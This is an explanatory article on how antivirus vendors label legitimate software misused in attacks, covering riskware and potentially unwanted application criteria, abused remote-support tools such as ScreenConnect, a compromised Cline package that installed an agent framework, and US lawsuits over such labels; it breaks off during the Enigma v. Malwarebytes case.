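# How security classification handles legitimate software used in attacks, from remote-access programs to AI agent frameworks

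## What a malware verdict decides, and why legitimate software is hard to judge

Security classification means deciding whether software is malicious, unwanted or acceptable, and what to do about it. This becomes difficult when an attacker uses legitimate software. In February 2026 someone used a compromised publishing token to release a version of Cline, an AI coding agent, whose only change was a command that installed another program, OpenClaw. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, is headed "Malicious code in cline" but describes OpenClaw as a legitimate project and "not malicious".

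Cline's developers distribute it through npm, a public registry from which programmers' tools fetch ready-made code packages by name. A package can carry an install script, a command that the package manager runs automatically during installation, before the programmer has started the new software or looked at it. The Cline package brought in OpenClaw without the programmer asking for it. OpenClaw is an agent framework, software that lets a language model run commands, read files and use online services on a machine. OSV's *MAL-2026-4526* (2026) describes a similar package, claw_messenger, whose install script starts a hidden process that installs the coding agent opencode-ai.

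An attack's payload is the software or commands it delivers to the victim's machine, whether or not they are harmful in themselves. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* calls the OpenClaw command a payload while noting that the command stole no credentials and installed no backdoor. Staging means putting tools and access in place on a machine for later steps, and an attacker can do much of it with legitimate software. In a campaign that Microsoft (2026) described in September, the intruders' installer fetched Node.js, a common program for running JavaScript, from its official source. The intruders then used it to run their own encrypted script. Anyone who examined only the copy of Node.js would have found nothing wrong with it.

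### The steps of a verdict

A verdict begins with the choice of what to examine. Microsoft's documentation for Defender, the antivirus program in Windows, lists separate engines for whole files, scripts, network activity, the memory of a running process, and the command line of every process before it starts. This choice often determines the verdict on legitimate tools. A package manager, for example, is a clean file, and any harm comes from the command someone gives it. In a registry, a verdict usually applies to one version of one package. OSV's Cline entry covers only version 2.3.0.

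The evidence for a verdict includes signatures, reputation and behavior. "Signature" has two meanings here. A detection signature is a pattern that researchers have drawn from known malware. A digital signature is a publisher's cryptographic seal on a file, which shows who issued the file and that nobody has since altered the parts the seal covers. A file's reputation depends on how well known it and its publisher are. Behavior is what a program does when it runs, either in an isolated test environment beforehand or on the user's own machine. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which large organizations run alongside antivirus or as part of it, rely heavily on behavior. They record what programs do on a machine as well as which files are there.

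Microsoft labels all unfamiliar software "unknown" until it has enough data. It then either finds no threat or classifies the program as malware or as one of several milder kinds of unwanted software. The full name of a detection is more detailed and includes a type, which in Microsoft's naming scheme describes what the malware does on the computer. In the Node.js campaign, Microsoft's antivirus labeled the scripts as trojans, which are malware posing as something harmless. Its EDR product raised alerts for "Suspicious Node.js process behavior", but neither label meant that Node.js itself was malware.

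The last step is the action, over which vendors give customers considerable control. Microsoft Defender assigns each detected threat a level from low to severe and handles it automatically by default, but administrators can choose for each level whether to quarantine the file, remove it or leave it alone. Software in the "unknown" class gets only a warning, which the user can dismiss.

Whether a security product blocks a program can depend on the choices of the user or their employer, as well as on whether the vendor considers the program dangerous. Kaspersky, an antivirus vendor, classifies legitimate programs that can do damage in the wrong hands as riskware, but its products don't detect them unless the user turns that setting on. text/plain's *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a blog post by a Microsoft employee who works on Defender, describes how a company that does not want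 its staff to run Notepad++, an ordinary text editor, can have Defender's antivirus engine block it. Staff who try to run the editor see what looks like a malware detection, though nobody thinks it is dangerous. The post calls this a disagreement between what the user wants and what the company allows.

### Five things to judge

Two analysts can agree on all the evidence about a program and still give it different labels, because they are judging different things.

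One criterion is capability, or what the software can do. The antivirus vendor F-Secure assigns each file a type "based on the actions it can perform". Capability is a very practical criterion because an analyst can assess it from the file alone, but it also covers a lot of useful software. Kaspersky's riskware class includes remote administration tools, password managers, file downloaders and web servers, all of which have functions an intruder would want.

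Another is the maker's intention. *RawMal-TF* (2025), a paper on a malware dataset, starts from the common definition of malware as software "intentionally created to perform unauthorized or harmful actions". OpenClaw and Node.js are clean under that definition, no matter who installs them or why, which may be why the paper adds that in practice people also define malware by behavior and context. Zeltser's definition in *What is Malware?* leaves out the maker: "Malware is code that is used to perform malicious actions." He concludes that the label depends less on a program's capabilities than on how the attacker uses it. This seems to describe what people care about, but it is awkward for a scanner to apply, because the same file could be malware on one computer and not on the next. Zeltser also quotes an older definition from NIST, the US standards agency, which describes a program "covertly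 inserted into another program" with intent to do harm. The intention that counts in that definition is that of whoever inserted the program, so its author could be innocent.

Consent is the third, and it mostly decides the verdict on stalkerware, apps that people use to secretly monitor a partner. Some legitimate apps have similar capabilities, and according to *Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), a paper on Google's efforts against stalkerware, "The critical difference lies in consent". Kaspersky (2016) applied the same test to remote administration programs, saying that one poses no threat if the user or a system administrator installed it. Software on the machine can rarely detect consent directly, so analysts look for indirect evidence. Kaspersky's example is mIRC, a legitimate chat program that some malware installs for its own use. The malware usually puts it in the Windows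 system folder, so a copy found there almost always means an infection.

The fourth is configuration, meaning the settings somebody gave the program, such as which server it connects to and whether it shows an icon while it runs. The fifth is present behavior. Under the rule in Kaspersky's *Not-a-Virus*, a riskware program becomes a trojan from the moment it starts to download malware components, even though its file has not changed. Kaspersky's product then blocks it whatever the user's settings.

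### One program in two pairs of hands

Remote monitoring and management (RMM) software, which IT staff use to control other people's computers from afar, shows how these five can differ. Kaspersky's *Adware, Pornware and Riskware* explains that administrators routinely install such programs to fix problems, that an intruder who installs the same program gets full control of the machine, and that antivirus software often cannot distinguish the two cases without asking the user. ScreenConnect, a widely used ConnectWise product, is a good example.

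| | The help desk installs it | An intruder installs it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | See and control the screen, run commands | The same |
| Maker's intention | Remote support | The same |
| Consent | The company chose the program | The employee thought she was opening a document |
| Configuration | Connects to the company's account; an icon shows that it is running | Connects to the intruder's server; the icon is off and a fake Windows update fills the screen |
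| Present behavior | A technician repairs a fault | The intruder runs scripts and installs further copies under false names |

*ConnectUnwise* (Go and Hahn, 2025), by two analysts at the security company G DATA, compares two ScreenConnect installers and reports that their program sections had the same hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if any byte does. The only substantial differences were in the certificate table, the part of a Windows program file that holds the digital signature. Windows leaves that table out of the hash that the signature protects, because a signature cannot cover itself. ConnectWise stored settings there, which meant it didn't have to sign the program again for each customer. Intruders could therefore choose the server address, window titles, icons and background image, and hide the signs of an active connection, without invalidating ConnectWise's signature.

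By the end of June 2025, ConnectWise had moved the settings into separate files that come with the installer. Go and Hahn report that intruders went on to use the new installers too. The signature no longer appears to vouch for the settings, but a scanner now has to check the accompanying files to find any difference between an intruder's installer and a legitimate one.

Go and Hahn chose to judge the software's configuration. They published a detection rule that matches only when the system tray icon and three other settings that would tell the user about a connection are all switched off. G DATA's products use the label "riskware" for samples with questionable settings and "backdoor", meaning a program that gives outsiders remote control, for samples that intruders have plainly abused. The milder label is sensible because the published rule would miss an intruder who leaves one of the four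 settings on, and would match the support software of a company that switches them all off to keep it out of sight.

Other vendors do not agree on an answer. MalwareBazaar, a site where researchers share malware samples, shows that 11 of 38 antivirus engines detected a signed ConnectWise file first seen in July 2025. The labels on the page include riskware, an exploit and a potentially unwanted application. For a ScreenConnect file from August 2026, MalwareBazaar lists a test run that ended in "No threats detected", but the same page shows a count of 106 malware samples with that file's signing certificate. The certificate belongs to ConnectWise, so a vendor that treated it as proof of malice would presumably flag the help desk's copy as well.

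Even consent given openly can rest on deception. Quick Assist, a Microsoft remote help program, comes preinstalled on Windows 11 and many other recent versions of Windows (Whitewood, 2026, *Quick, You Need Assistance!*), so there may be no installation to judge and no suspicious file to find. Microsoft (2026) investigated a November 2025 case in which a caller posing as IT support failed with two employees, then persuaded a third to grant access through Quick Assist. The third employee thought they were accepting help from a colleague. Nothing about the program itself could have revealed the deception, so the company had to notice what the caller did next to catch the attack. For such attacks, Microsoft advises watching for a remote help session followed immediately by a command prompt or PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool. Real technicians also open command prompts, so this sequence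 justifies a closer look but isn't enough for a verdict.

*Living Off Trusted Software* describes how analysts at the security company TrendAI ran into all of these problems with ScreenConnect while responding to intrusions for customers. The paper reports that "benign and malicious use look nearly identical." Some of the copies the analysts flagged turned out to be approved support tools. In other cases the customer did use ScreenConnect, but the copy on the machine was someone else's. Several intruders had downloaded their copies through ConnectWise's own cloud service, so the web address looked trustworthy too. The analysts came to rely on the particular copy, the server it connected to and the place it came from. To use that evidence, an analyst has to know which copies and servers the customer has approved, and no vendor can supply that knowledge in a list of bad files.

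### Missed attacks and false alarms

A verdict can be wrong in two ways. A false negative, or missed attack, leaves something harmful in place. A false positive, or false alarm, is defined by Microsoft as the detection of a file or process as malicious "even though the entity isn't a threat". With ordinary malware, whether a verdict is wrong depends only on the file, so the vendor can correct an error once for everyone. Dual-use software has legitimate uses and capabilities that also serve an attacker, so detecting the same file can be a false alarm in one office and correct in another.

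When security software misses an attack, the owner of the machine suffers the harm. Go and Hahn found that, as late as May 2025, most antivirus products did not detect maliciously configured ScreenConnect as malware. Victims were turning to public help forums, and one described fake update screens and a mouse that moved by itself. In a company, an attack that fools one person usually harms others too. The intruders in the Node.js campaign moved from the first computer toward the domain controllers, the servers that manage everyone's accounts. Microsoft associates this pattern with the run-up to data theft and ransomware.

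False alarms affect more people than missed attacks do, but harm each of them less. A user loses a program in the middle of a working day. Its developer has to persuade the vendor to withdraw the detection, and text/plain advises developers to protect themselves beforehand by signing every file they can. A company's security staff have to review and classify the false alerts. Because ordinary use is far more common than attacks, even a rule that seldom errs can produce mostly false alarms. Software that a company wrote for itself can also trigger them, and Microsoft's troubleshooting pages cover an in-house program that sets off Defender's behavior monitoring merely by opening certain types of file.

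The usual fix for a repeated false alarm is an exclusion, an instruction to the antivirus program to ignore a given file or folder. This carries little risk for a text editor, but for a remote support program it can replace a false alarm with a missed attack, because an administrator who exempts the help desk's copy by its name or publisher may also exempt an intruder's copy.

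## How antivirus vendors label software between clean and malicious

Most antivirus vendors have labels for software that is neither clean nor malware, and these labels cover two kinds of software. A potentially unwanted application (PUA), which some vendors call a potentially unwanted program (PUP), causes problems for its own user, for example by arriving inside another program's installer or being very hard to remove. Riskware is Kaspersky's name for legitimate programs that an intruder could misuse, such as remote support software. ESET, another antivirus vendor, calls much the same group "potentially unsafe". Most of the vendors' detailed rules cover PUAs, and PUA detection is more likely than riskware detection to be on by default.

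### How the category began

In the early 2000s, makers of free programs often earned money by including other companies' advertising software. Kazaa, a popular file-sharing program, came with Gator, which tracked users' web browsing and showed them pop-up ads. Most users had technically agreed to this by clicking through the license terms. That made the label "malware" hard to defend, and some advertising companies sued over even milder labels. MajorGeeks, a software download site, credits the antivirus company McAfee with coining a more cautious term, "potentially unwanted."

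In 2005 the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, brought together security companies, other technology firms and consumer groups as the Anti-Spyware Coalition. The coalition's definition covered technologies deployed without appropriate consent, or built in a way that impairs users' control over their privacy and security, their computer's resources or their personal information. The coalition also listed the underlying technologies, including advertising software, remote control software and security analysis tools, with reasons why people might or might not want each. It therefore applied the same questions about consent and control to toolbars and remote support programs, whereas most vendors now ask about consent only for toolbars.

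By the 2010s, bundling had become an industry known as pay-per-install. A company that wanted its program on more computers paid a network for each installation, and the network paid other developers to offer the program in their own installers. Two studies from 2016 measured the results.

*Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services* (Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero, 2016) analyzed 8 billion events that Symantec's antivirus products recorded on 3.9 million machines over 19 months in 2013 and 2014. It found potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) on 54% of the machines. The two most widespread PUP publishers ranked 15th and 24th among all software publishers. Other PUPs carried out 65% of PUP downloads, and 24 pay-per-install services distributed over a quarter of all PUPs. PUPs and malware sometimes installed each other, but they mostly spread by separate routes,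 which gave vendors a practical reason to keep PUPs in a separate class. The sample included only Symantec customers, so the 54% may not hold for people who used other antivirus products or none.

*Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (Thomas et al., 2016) followed four of the largest pay-per-install networks for a year and classified the programs they offered. The main buyers were makers of programs that inserted advertisements into web pages, programs that took over browser settings, and "cleanup" utilities. They paid between $0.10 and $1.50 per installation. Using data from Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous sites and downloads, the researchers estimated that the networks caused more than 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Many of these attempts will have ended at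 a browser warning.

Both studies describe home computing at a time when bundling was at or near its height. A later study by Kotzias and colleagues, *Mind Your Own Business* (2019), covered 82 million client computers at 28,000 enterprises over nearly three years. Between 13% and 41% of the computers encountered at least one malware or PUP file, and malware was much more common than PUPs. Encountering a file is a looser measure than having a program installed, so the gap between companies and the homes of 2013 was probably even wider than the difference in percentages. MajorGeeks considers the toolbar and bundling trade "pretty much old news", mainly because of Google, and complains that antivirus companies have since stretched the PUP concept to cover other things.

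Vendors changed their criteria in different directions. Johnson, who worked at the Microsoft Malware Protection Center, explained in 2013 that Microsoft had adopted a smaller, more focused set because it did not want to be "the Internet-police". Malwarebytes, which had become known for removing software that other products left behind, became stricter. In *Malwarebytes Adopts Aggressive PUP Policy*, Kleczynski, who runs the company, announced that it would target potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) that most of its users found annoying or misleading, as well as those that were mostly harmful and deceptive. *Malwarebytes gets tougher on PUPs* (Kleczynski, 2016) reports that by 2015 the company was removing about 500 million "traces" of PUPs a month. One program can leave many traces, so this figure is a poor measure of how many people had one. Kleczynski tightened the criteria again in 2016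 because PUP makers were changing their products just enough to get around them.

Each antivirus vendor had its own changing rules for developers to follow. AppEsteem, founded in 2016 by a former Microsoft antimalware manager, offers a common set. It certifies programs that meet its published requirements and keeps a public list of "Deceptors", programs that violate the most important requirements. Antivirus vendors can use the certifications and the Deceptor list but don't have to follow either. Developers pay for certification, which gives AppEsteem a reason to be lenient, but vendors would soon stop trusting its certificates if it were.

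### Rules about how a program treats its user

Microsoft has two separate classes here, and their names are confusingly similar. Microsoft uses "unwanted software" for programs that take choice or control away from the user. Examples include software that installs other software without permission, hides the fact that it is running, exaggerates problems with the computer's health or lacks a standard way to uninstall it. PUA is a milder class that Microsoft says is not malware, and it has seven categories:

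- software that shows advertisements or promotions for other products
- torrent software, for sharing files directly between users' computers
- cryptomining software, which uses the computer to earn cryptocurrency
- bundlers, which offer to install software from other companies or software they don't need in order to run
- marketing software that reports on users' activities
- software that tries to evade security products
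- software with a "poor industry reputation", meaning that other trusted security vendors detect it

Torrent and cryptomining software count as potentially unwanted applications (PUA) only on company computers. This distinction makes sense as a rule about what employers tolerate, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the software is.

Malwarebytes' *PUP Reconsideration Information* lists many of the same behaviors, including deceptive advertising, bundling that users must opt out of, scare tactics, fake installers and difficult removal. The criteria also include mostly negative user ratings and anything that diminishes the "end user experience." If a program's behavior is questionable but fits none of the criteria, Malwarebytes may list it anyway: "In other words, we use our judgment." This makes the rules harder to evade, but even a developer who has read them carefully can't be sure of passing.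 Malwarebytes and Microsoft reserve the right to change their criteria without notice.

ESET's *Potentially unwanted applications* describes software whose intent is less clearly malicious than a virus's or a trojan's, but which may do things the user did not approve or expect. Part of the test is whether users might object if they knew what the program would do once installed. ESET applies this test to software wrappers, which some download sites use to bundle extra software with a program, often without telling the program's developer. It also applies the test to registry cleaners, which claim to repair the Windows settings database. ESET objects that some of these cleaners produce misleading reports to sell a subscription. Microsoft adopted a similar rule against free cleaners that frighten people into buying the paid version.

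Kaspersky classifies adware by whether it notifies the user before installing itself. The company accepts that adware usually has the user's formal consent, even if the user merely overlooked a preselected box, and labels such programs "not-a-virus". If the adware gives no notice, Kaspersky treats it as a trojan and blocks it at once. Two programs that show identical advertisements can therefore end up in different classes because only one notifies the user. An analyst can check whether an installer gives notice, but not what the user understood.

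A vendor that publishes rules of this kind can change how programs behave as well as block them, because developers can revise their software to comply. Malwarebytes detected PC Matic, a computer maintenance program from PC Pitstop, as potentially unwanted until its maker stopped using scare tactics and took registry cleaning out of the default settings. Kleczynski then updated *Why Malwarebytes detects PC Pitstop as Potentially Unwanted* to say that the detection had ended.

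These rules do much less to stop intruders. A well-made remote support program shows no advertisements, explains what it does and uninstalls cleanly, so it passes nearly every test. It may even ask for consent, but an intruder who runs the installer can give it. Microsoft's rule against installing other software without permission does apply here, but it counts against the program that installed the remote support program. OSV's split verdict on the Cline package follows the same logic.

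Under Microsoft's rule on hidden activity, software that stores or transmits a user's activities "shouldn't include an option" to conceal that it does so. On a strict reading, ScreenConnect's option to hide its icon might break this rule. But a help desk's copy has the same option as an attacker's, so Microsoft would have to label both or neither.

### Rules about what an intruder could do with a program

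Antivirus vendors start with a program's functions when deciding whether it is riskware. The documentation for Kaspersky's business product lists types of legitimate software that intruders can use, including RemoteAdmin for remote administration, PSWTool for programs that recover forgotten passwords, and Downloader for programs that can download files in hidden mode. For most types, Kaspersky describes both ordinary and criminal uses. It rates the whole group as a medium danger, the same level as adware and hacking tools.

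Kaspersky distinguishes backdoors from legal remote administration programs by their ability to get into a system and install themselves without help, which it says only backdoors have. This distinction doesn't help when an intruder uses a script, another program or a deceived employee to install the software. Kaspersky's list of legitimate software also includes FraudTool, a category for fake antivirus programs that report infections but "do not find or disinfect anything", and it is hard to see what makes those legitimate.

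ESET defines a potentially unsafe application as legitimate software, possibly commercial, that attackers might misuse. Its examples include keyloggers, which record what someone types, and password-cracking tools. Sophos, which sells mainly to businesses, classes such tools as potentially unwanted applications (PUAs). Its firewall help page *Block potentially unwanted applications* once gave remote administration and hacking tools as examples of programs "generally considered unsuitable for most business networks". Sophos has since dropped the examples and now describes PUAs as programs that are not malicious by design but may not suit a business.

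"Riskware" does not mean the same thing at every company, or even within one. Kaspersky's *What is Riskware?*, written for general readers, extends the term to legitimate programs that pose risks because of security flaws, incompatibility or legal violations. Malwarebytes' *Riskware* gives five grounds for the label. A program may:

- violate the terms of service of other software or of a platform
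- stop another program from receiving updates
- be illegal in the user's country
- serve as a backdoor for other malware
- indicate that other malware is present

Only the fourth is about what an intruder could do with the program. ThreatDown, the catalog of Malwarebytes' business line, lists as riskware both MeshAgent, part of an open-source remote management system, and AutoKMS, a tool for activating Microsoft products without paying for them.

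Malwarebytes uses the label *RiskWare.MisusedLegit* for legitimate files that it suspects of serving a malicious purpose, often because they are in a folder where they would not normally be. Kaspersky uses a similar clue for the chat program mIRC. Malwarebytes says that such a file is often part of an attacker's toolkit and that a detection always deserves investigation unless there is a legitimate explanation. This seems better than labeling every copy, since it uses a fact about the particular machine. However, an intruder who knows the rule can put the file in its usual folder to avoid detection, and an administrator who keeps portable tools in an unusual folder will trigger a false alarm.

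Microsoft's published criteria have no riskware class. They list "hacktool" as a type of malware and define it by capability, as a tool "that can be used to gain unauthorized access to your device". Taken literally, this would include most remote support programs, but Microsoft evidently doesn't read it that way, because it ships one with Windows. A separate class, "tampering software", covers tools that lower a device's security, for instance by disabling antivirus products or blocking updates. Another class covers software and drivers with exploitable flaws, which are often unintentional. Neither class fits well when an intruder uses a remote support program that has no such flaws.

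Capability rules also miss attacks, because they list only the functions that someone considered dangerous enough to name. None of Kaspersky's types describes a general-purpose program for running code, such as Node.js, and adding one would label a tool that many programmers use every day. Developers of riskware also have no easy remedy of the kind PC Pitstop had, since a remote support program, for example, would be of little use without remote control.

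### What users see if they change nothing

The default settings matter at least as much as the criteria, since many people never change them.

| Label | Main test | Default | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUA (Microsoft) | Advertising, bundling, evasion, reputation | On for home users since 2021; varies for companies | A notification, and the program does not run |
| Adware (Kaspersky) | Advertising, with the user's formal consent | On | A yellow "not-a-virus" notice |
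| Riskware (Kaspersky) | Functions useful to an intruder | Off in most products | Nothing; if switched on, a notice naming the function |
| Potentially unwanted (ESET) | Unexpected or misleading behavior | The user decides during installation | A warning with a choice of actions |
| Potentially unsafe (ESET) | Legitimate software open to misuse | Off | Nothing |
| PUP (Malwarebytes) | Deception, bundling, removal, user ratings | On in the business product; "Always" recommended at home | Usually quarantine, with an option to keep the program |
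| Riskware (Malwarebytes) | Five grounds, including possible use as a backdoor | On | Usually quarantine, with an option to keep the program |

Microsoft's pages disagree about whether Windows blocks potentially unwanted applications by default. *Potentially unwanted apps are blocked by default* dates the change to blocking by default in Windows 10 to early August 2021. *Protect your PC from potentially unwanted applications* describes blocking as "turned off by default for enterprise and consumer customers", then advises readers to leave it on. The first page is more credible because it gives a date, and the second probably contains an outdated sentence. Both statements refer to the Windows setting. The Edge browser has a separate setting that blocks downloads of such programs, and it is off by default.

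On company computers, whether Defender blocks a potentially unwanted application (PUA) by default depends on the version of Windows and on whether the computer reports to Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's EDR product. Microsoft's 2025 documentation listed blocking as the default on many of the computers that report to it, but "audit mode" as the default on those running recent versions of Windows 11. In audit mode, Defender only logs the program, so an employee sees no warning. Microsoft recommends that administrators start in this mode to find false alarms before they block anything. When Defender blocks a PUA, the notice looks like any other threat notice except that the name begins with "PUA:".

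Kaspersky also distinguishes the two by color, with yellow frames for "not-a-virus" and red ones for trojans. Its riskware notices describe what the program is for, such as remote administration, and never use the word "riskware". By default, Kaspersky only notifies the user and leaves the program in place so as not to hinder legitimate use. It generally leaves riskware detection off, but the setup screen of Kaspersky Free came with the option selected, and Kaspersky advised people who often install new programs to keep it on. Kaspersky warns that its business product may block the remote administration program Radmin until an administrator makes an exclusion. The administrator can exclude a program by name or by type, and excluding the type RemoteAdmin covers every program Kaspersky puts in that class.

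ESET lets customers choose during installation whether to detect potentially unwanted applications (PUAs), and labels the button that turns detection on "recommended". When ESET later detects a PUA, the customer can remove or ignore it, and an advanced option exempts every file with the same detection name.

Malwarebytes is the strictest of the four vendors with potentially unwanted programs (PUPs). *PUP and PUM FAQs*, from its business line ThreatDown, states that PUPs "are not considered malicious", but the business products remove them automatically. ThreatDown's standard policy for Windows and Mac workstations treats PUPs as malware by default. Version 4 of the home product let users ignore PUPs, receive a warning or choose "Always", which Malwarebytes recommended, and automatic quarantine was on by default. The milder label makes little difference to how these products handle a program,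 though it indicates to users that keeping the program may be reasonable.

By default, Kaspersky and ESET products will therefore probably warn users about an advertising toolbar, but may not warn them about a remote administration program that a stranger installed. Both companies' products can still detect the attack in other ways, such as by catching a malicious script that installed the program or by detecting what the program does afterward. Kaspersky leaves riskware detection off because it says users should decide for themselves. A warning would annoy most people who have such a program on purpose, but the people who need the warning are the least likely to know that the setting exists.

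### Why engines disagree about the same file

Vendors disagree partly because their categories differ. Microsoft classes hacktools as malware, and Kaspersky puts them under "malicious tools". F-Secure files its "Hack-Tool" type under potentially unwanted applications (PUA), and ESET treats a password cracker as a legitimate but potentially unsafe program. Even if analysts at all four companies agreed completely about what a tool does and who uses it, their labels would still range from malware to legitimate program.

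An engine with its riskware class switched off reports nothing for a remote support program, and on a website that compares engines this looks the same as a verdict of "clean". The engines that did not flag the signed ConnectWise file on MalwareBazaar therefore did not necessarily find it harmless. Some may have identified the program but been set not to report riskware.

Verdicts also change over time. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied VirusTotal, a website that runs each submitted file through dozens of antivirus engines. They collected daily verdicts from 65 engines on more than 14,000 files for a year, and manually verified whether some of the files were malicious. Individual engines changed their verdicts, sometimes back and forth. Labeling a file malicious only when a certain number of engines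 agreed gave more stable results, provided the threshold was sensible. Relying on a few engines with a good reputation did not always work well. The researchers treated every verdict as either malicious or benign, so they did not measure further disagreement about whether a program is a trojan, riskware or a PUA.

They also found groups of engines whose verdicts were too strongly correlated to count as independent. Vendors license one another's engines and share samples, and some openly use other vendors' detections. Microsoft's "poor industry reputation" category, for example, lets it detect a program because other trusted vendors do. This is reasonable when several companies have examined the program separately. Their detections are much weaker evidence if they all copied the first company, because a single mistake can then look like a consensus.

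Vendors sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong. AV-Comparatives, an independent testing company, notes in its *False Alarm Test March 2025* (2025) that no product is immune from false positives, but some produce more than others. The testers have to choose a set of clean files to measure this, because no complete collection of legitimate software exists. Dual-use programs fit poorly in such a set because no single verdict on them suits every customer.

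For software between clean and malicious, the names that antivirus engines give a file are more informative than the number of engines that detect it. "RemoteAdmin" from one vendor and "potentially unsafe" from another together identify the file as a remote administration program, which its maker would not dispute. A backdoor or trojan label means the vendor considers the file malicious, which is a reason to ask what its analysts saw. A developer who thinks a label is wrong may have to ask several vendors to change it, because each vendor decides for itself and a detection that one keeps can count against the program at another.

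## When software makers contest a label

A developer who thinks a label is wrong normally starts by sending the security vendor a false-positive submission, which includes the file, the name of the detection, and an explanation of why it is a mistake. The vendor's analysts re-examine the file using the vendor's own criteria. The company then decides, without outside review, whether to keep the detection or withdraw it in a later update.

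Contesting a label works best when the vendor has made a technical mistake, such as a detection signature that also matches a harmless file. It is much less likely to succeed when the analysts understood the program and object to what it does. The developer can then change the program, as PC Pitstop did with PC Matic, or try to change the analysts' minds. When Malwarebytes tightened its criteria for potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) in October 2016, it admitted that it sometimes made mistakes and gave an email address for reconsideration requests. The announcement appears in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (Clifton, Baker and Bumatay, 2023), a court decision in the dispute that followed.

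In 2018, EnigmaSoft, the maker of a security program called SpyHunter 5, asked Malwarebytes to reconsider its label. EnigmaSoft's side alleges that Malwarebytes gave no formal explanation and left the label in place, according to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2024). The request was not typical, since an affiliate of EnigmaSoft had been suing Malwarebytes for almost two years.

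A software maker's last resort is a lawsuit. Three decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, show how far such a lawsuit can get in the US.

### Zango and the immunity for blocking software

Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed one of its programs and agreed to see advertisements while they browsed. Kaspersky's security software classified the programs as adware and blocked them. Zango sued, partly for interference with its business. *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (Rymer and Fisher, 2009) records Zango's complaint that Kaspersky's users had no real choice, because clicking "Allow" brought up a second warning and still did not let them install the program, and a checkbox meant to stop repeated warnings did nothing. Zango said that McAfee, Norton and Webroot let their customers ignore the warning. It also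 said that it always obtained consent and made its software easy to remove. A 2006 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to do both.

The court never decided who was right about the software, because it first had to decide whether Zango could sue over the blocking at all. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post, also protects companies that supply blocking tools. Under paragraph (c)(2)(B), a company cannot be held liable for giving people the technical means to restrict access to material that the company or the user considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable". Congress was thinking mainly of parents who wanted to keep pornography off the family computer. Paragraph (c)(2)(A) covers companies that restrict access themselves and requires them to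 act in good faith, a condition that paragraph (B) does not mention.

Zango argued that this protection was for websites and internet providers. But the law covers any "interactive computer service", which it defines to include makers of filtering software that connects many users to a server. The court held that Kaspersky qualified because its product filtered software and fetched updated malware definitions from Kaspersky's servers. Zango objected that almost every program updates itself online. The court replied that word processors and video games still wouldn't qualify, because they don't filter anything. It added that a user who disliked Kaspersky's choices could uninstall the product and buy another.

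No judge dissented, but Judge Fisher wrote separately to warn that a vendor could use this immunity to block a competitor, or software "merely at its malicious whim". Customers who did not know about the blocking would have no reason to switch products. Fisher voted for Kaspersky partly because Zango had not properly argued on appeal that its software was unobjectionable, which left the limits of "objectionable" for a later case. Zango had shut down a few months before the ruling, as the law professor Goldman noted in *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)*.

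### A lawsuit between competitors

Enigma Software Group, which competes with Malwarebytes in security software, brought the later case. For eight years neither company's products had flagged the other's. On October 5, 2016, Malwarebytes introduced its stricter criteria and began flagging two Enigma programs as PUPs: SpyHunter 4, which removes malware, and RegHunter 2, a privacy and clean-up tool. Enigma sued two days later.

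The companies disagree about the reason for the label. Enigma alleges retaliation. It had already sued Bleeping Computer, a review site that it says earned commissions from Malwarebytes, and had demanded evidence from Malwarebytes for that case. Malwarebytes calls Enigma's programs "scareware" that made harmless files and browser cookies look alarming. In December 2016 Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products, and Malwarebytes responded by blocking Enigma's web addresses with the message "Malicious Website Blocked".

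The trial court dismissed the case under the Zango ruling. In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (Schroeder and Rawlinson, 2019), the appeals court held by two votes to one, with Judge Rawlinson dissenting, that section 230(c)(2) does not protect a vendor that blocks a program in order to harm a competitor. Judge Schroeder relied on the goals Congress had written into the law, which include a competitive market and more user control. She reasoned that people who buy security software would not expect it to block something useful merely to hurt a rival. But she rejected Enigma's broader argument that "objectionable" covers only sexual, violent or similar material, and suggested that spam, malware and adware could qualify.

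Judge Rawlinson argued in dissent that the law's text protects the blocking of whatever the provider considers objectionable, with no exception for competitors, and that Congress should narrow the law if it is too broad. On the wording alone, she seems to have the better argument. Even Tushnet (2020), a law professor, notes in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, a blog post named after the case, that this limit is not in the statute. But the majority's reading avoids a strange result, in which a law meant to give users more control protects a company that secretly takes it away.

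Tushnet also points out that the majority removed a broad statement from the September 2019 version of its opinion before issuing the final version in December. The statement said that blocking could not depend on who had produced the material. Keeping it might have caused trouble for any antivirus vendor that considers a publisher's reputation, as most do.

The court decided only that the case could continue. At this stage it had to take Enigma's allegations as true, so it did not rule on whether Malwarebytes had acted out of rivalry. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

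The Zango ruling still applies to companies that do not compete with the vendor. At least two trial courts had relied on it to dismiss suits by PC Drivers Headquarters over Malwarebytes' PUP label. A company that makes a remote support program but sells no security software would therefore probably lose if it sued a specialist antivirus vendor for blocking the program. It might have a better chance against Microsoft, which makes both Defender and Quick Assist, because it could allege the same motive that Enigma did. Neither the Zango nor the Enigma decision ruled on such a claim, so both predictions are inferences from their reasoning.

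### Labels that can be false

Malwarebytes could not rely on immunity, so it argued that its labels were opinions. Enigma's main claim, false advertising under the Lanham Act (a federal law on trademarks and unfair competition), required a false statement of fact. The trial court agreed with Malwarebytes in 2021 and dismissed the case again, but the Ninth Circuit reversed most of that decision in June 2023.

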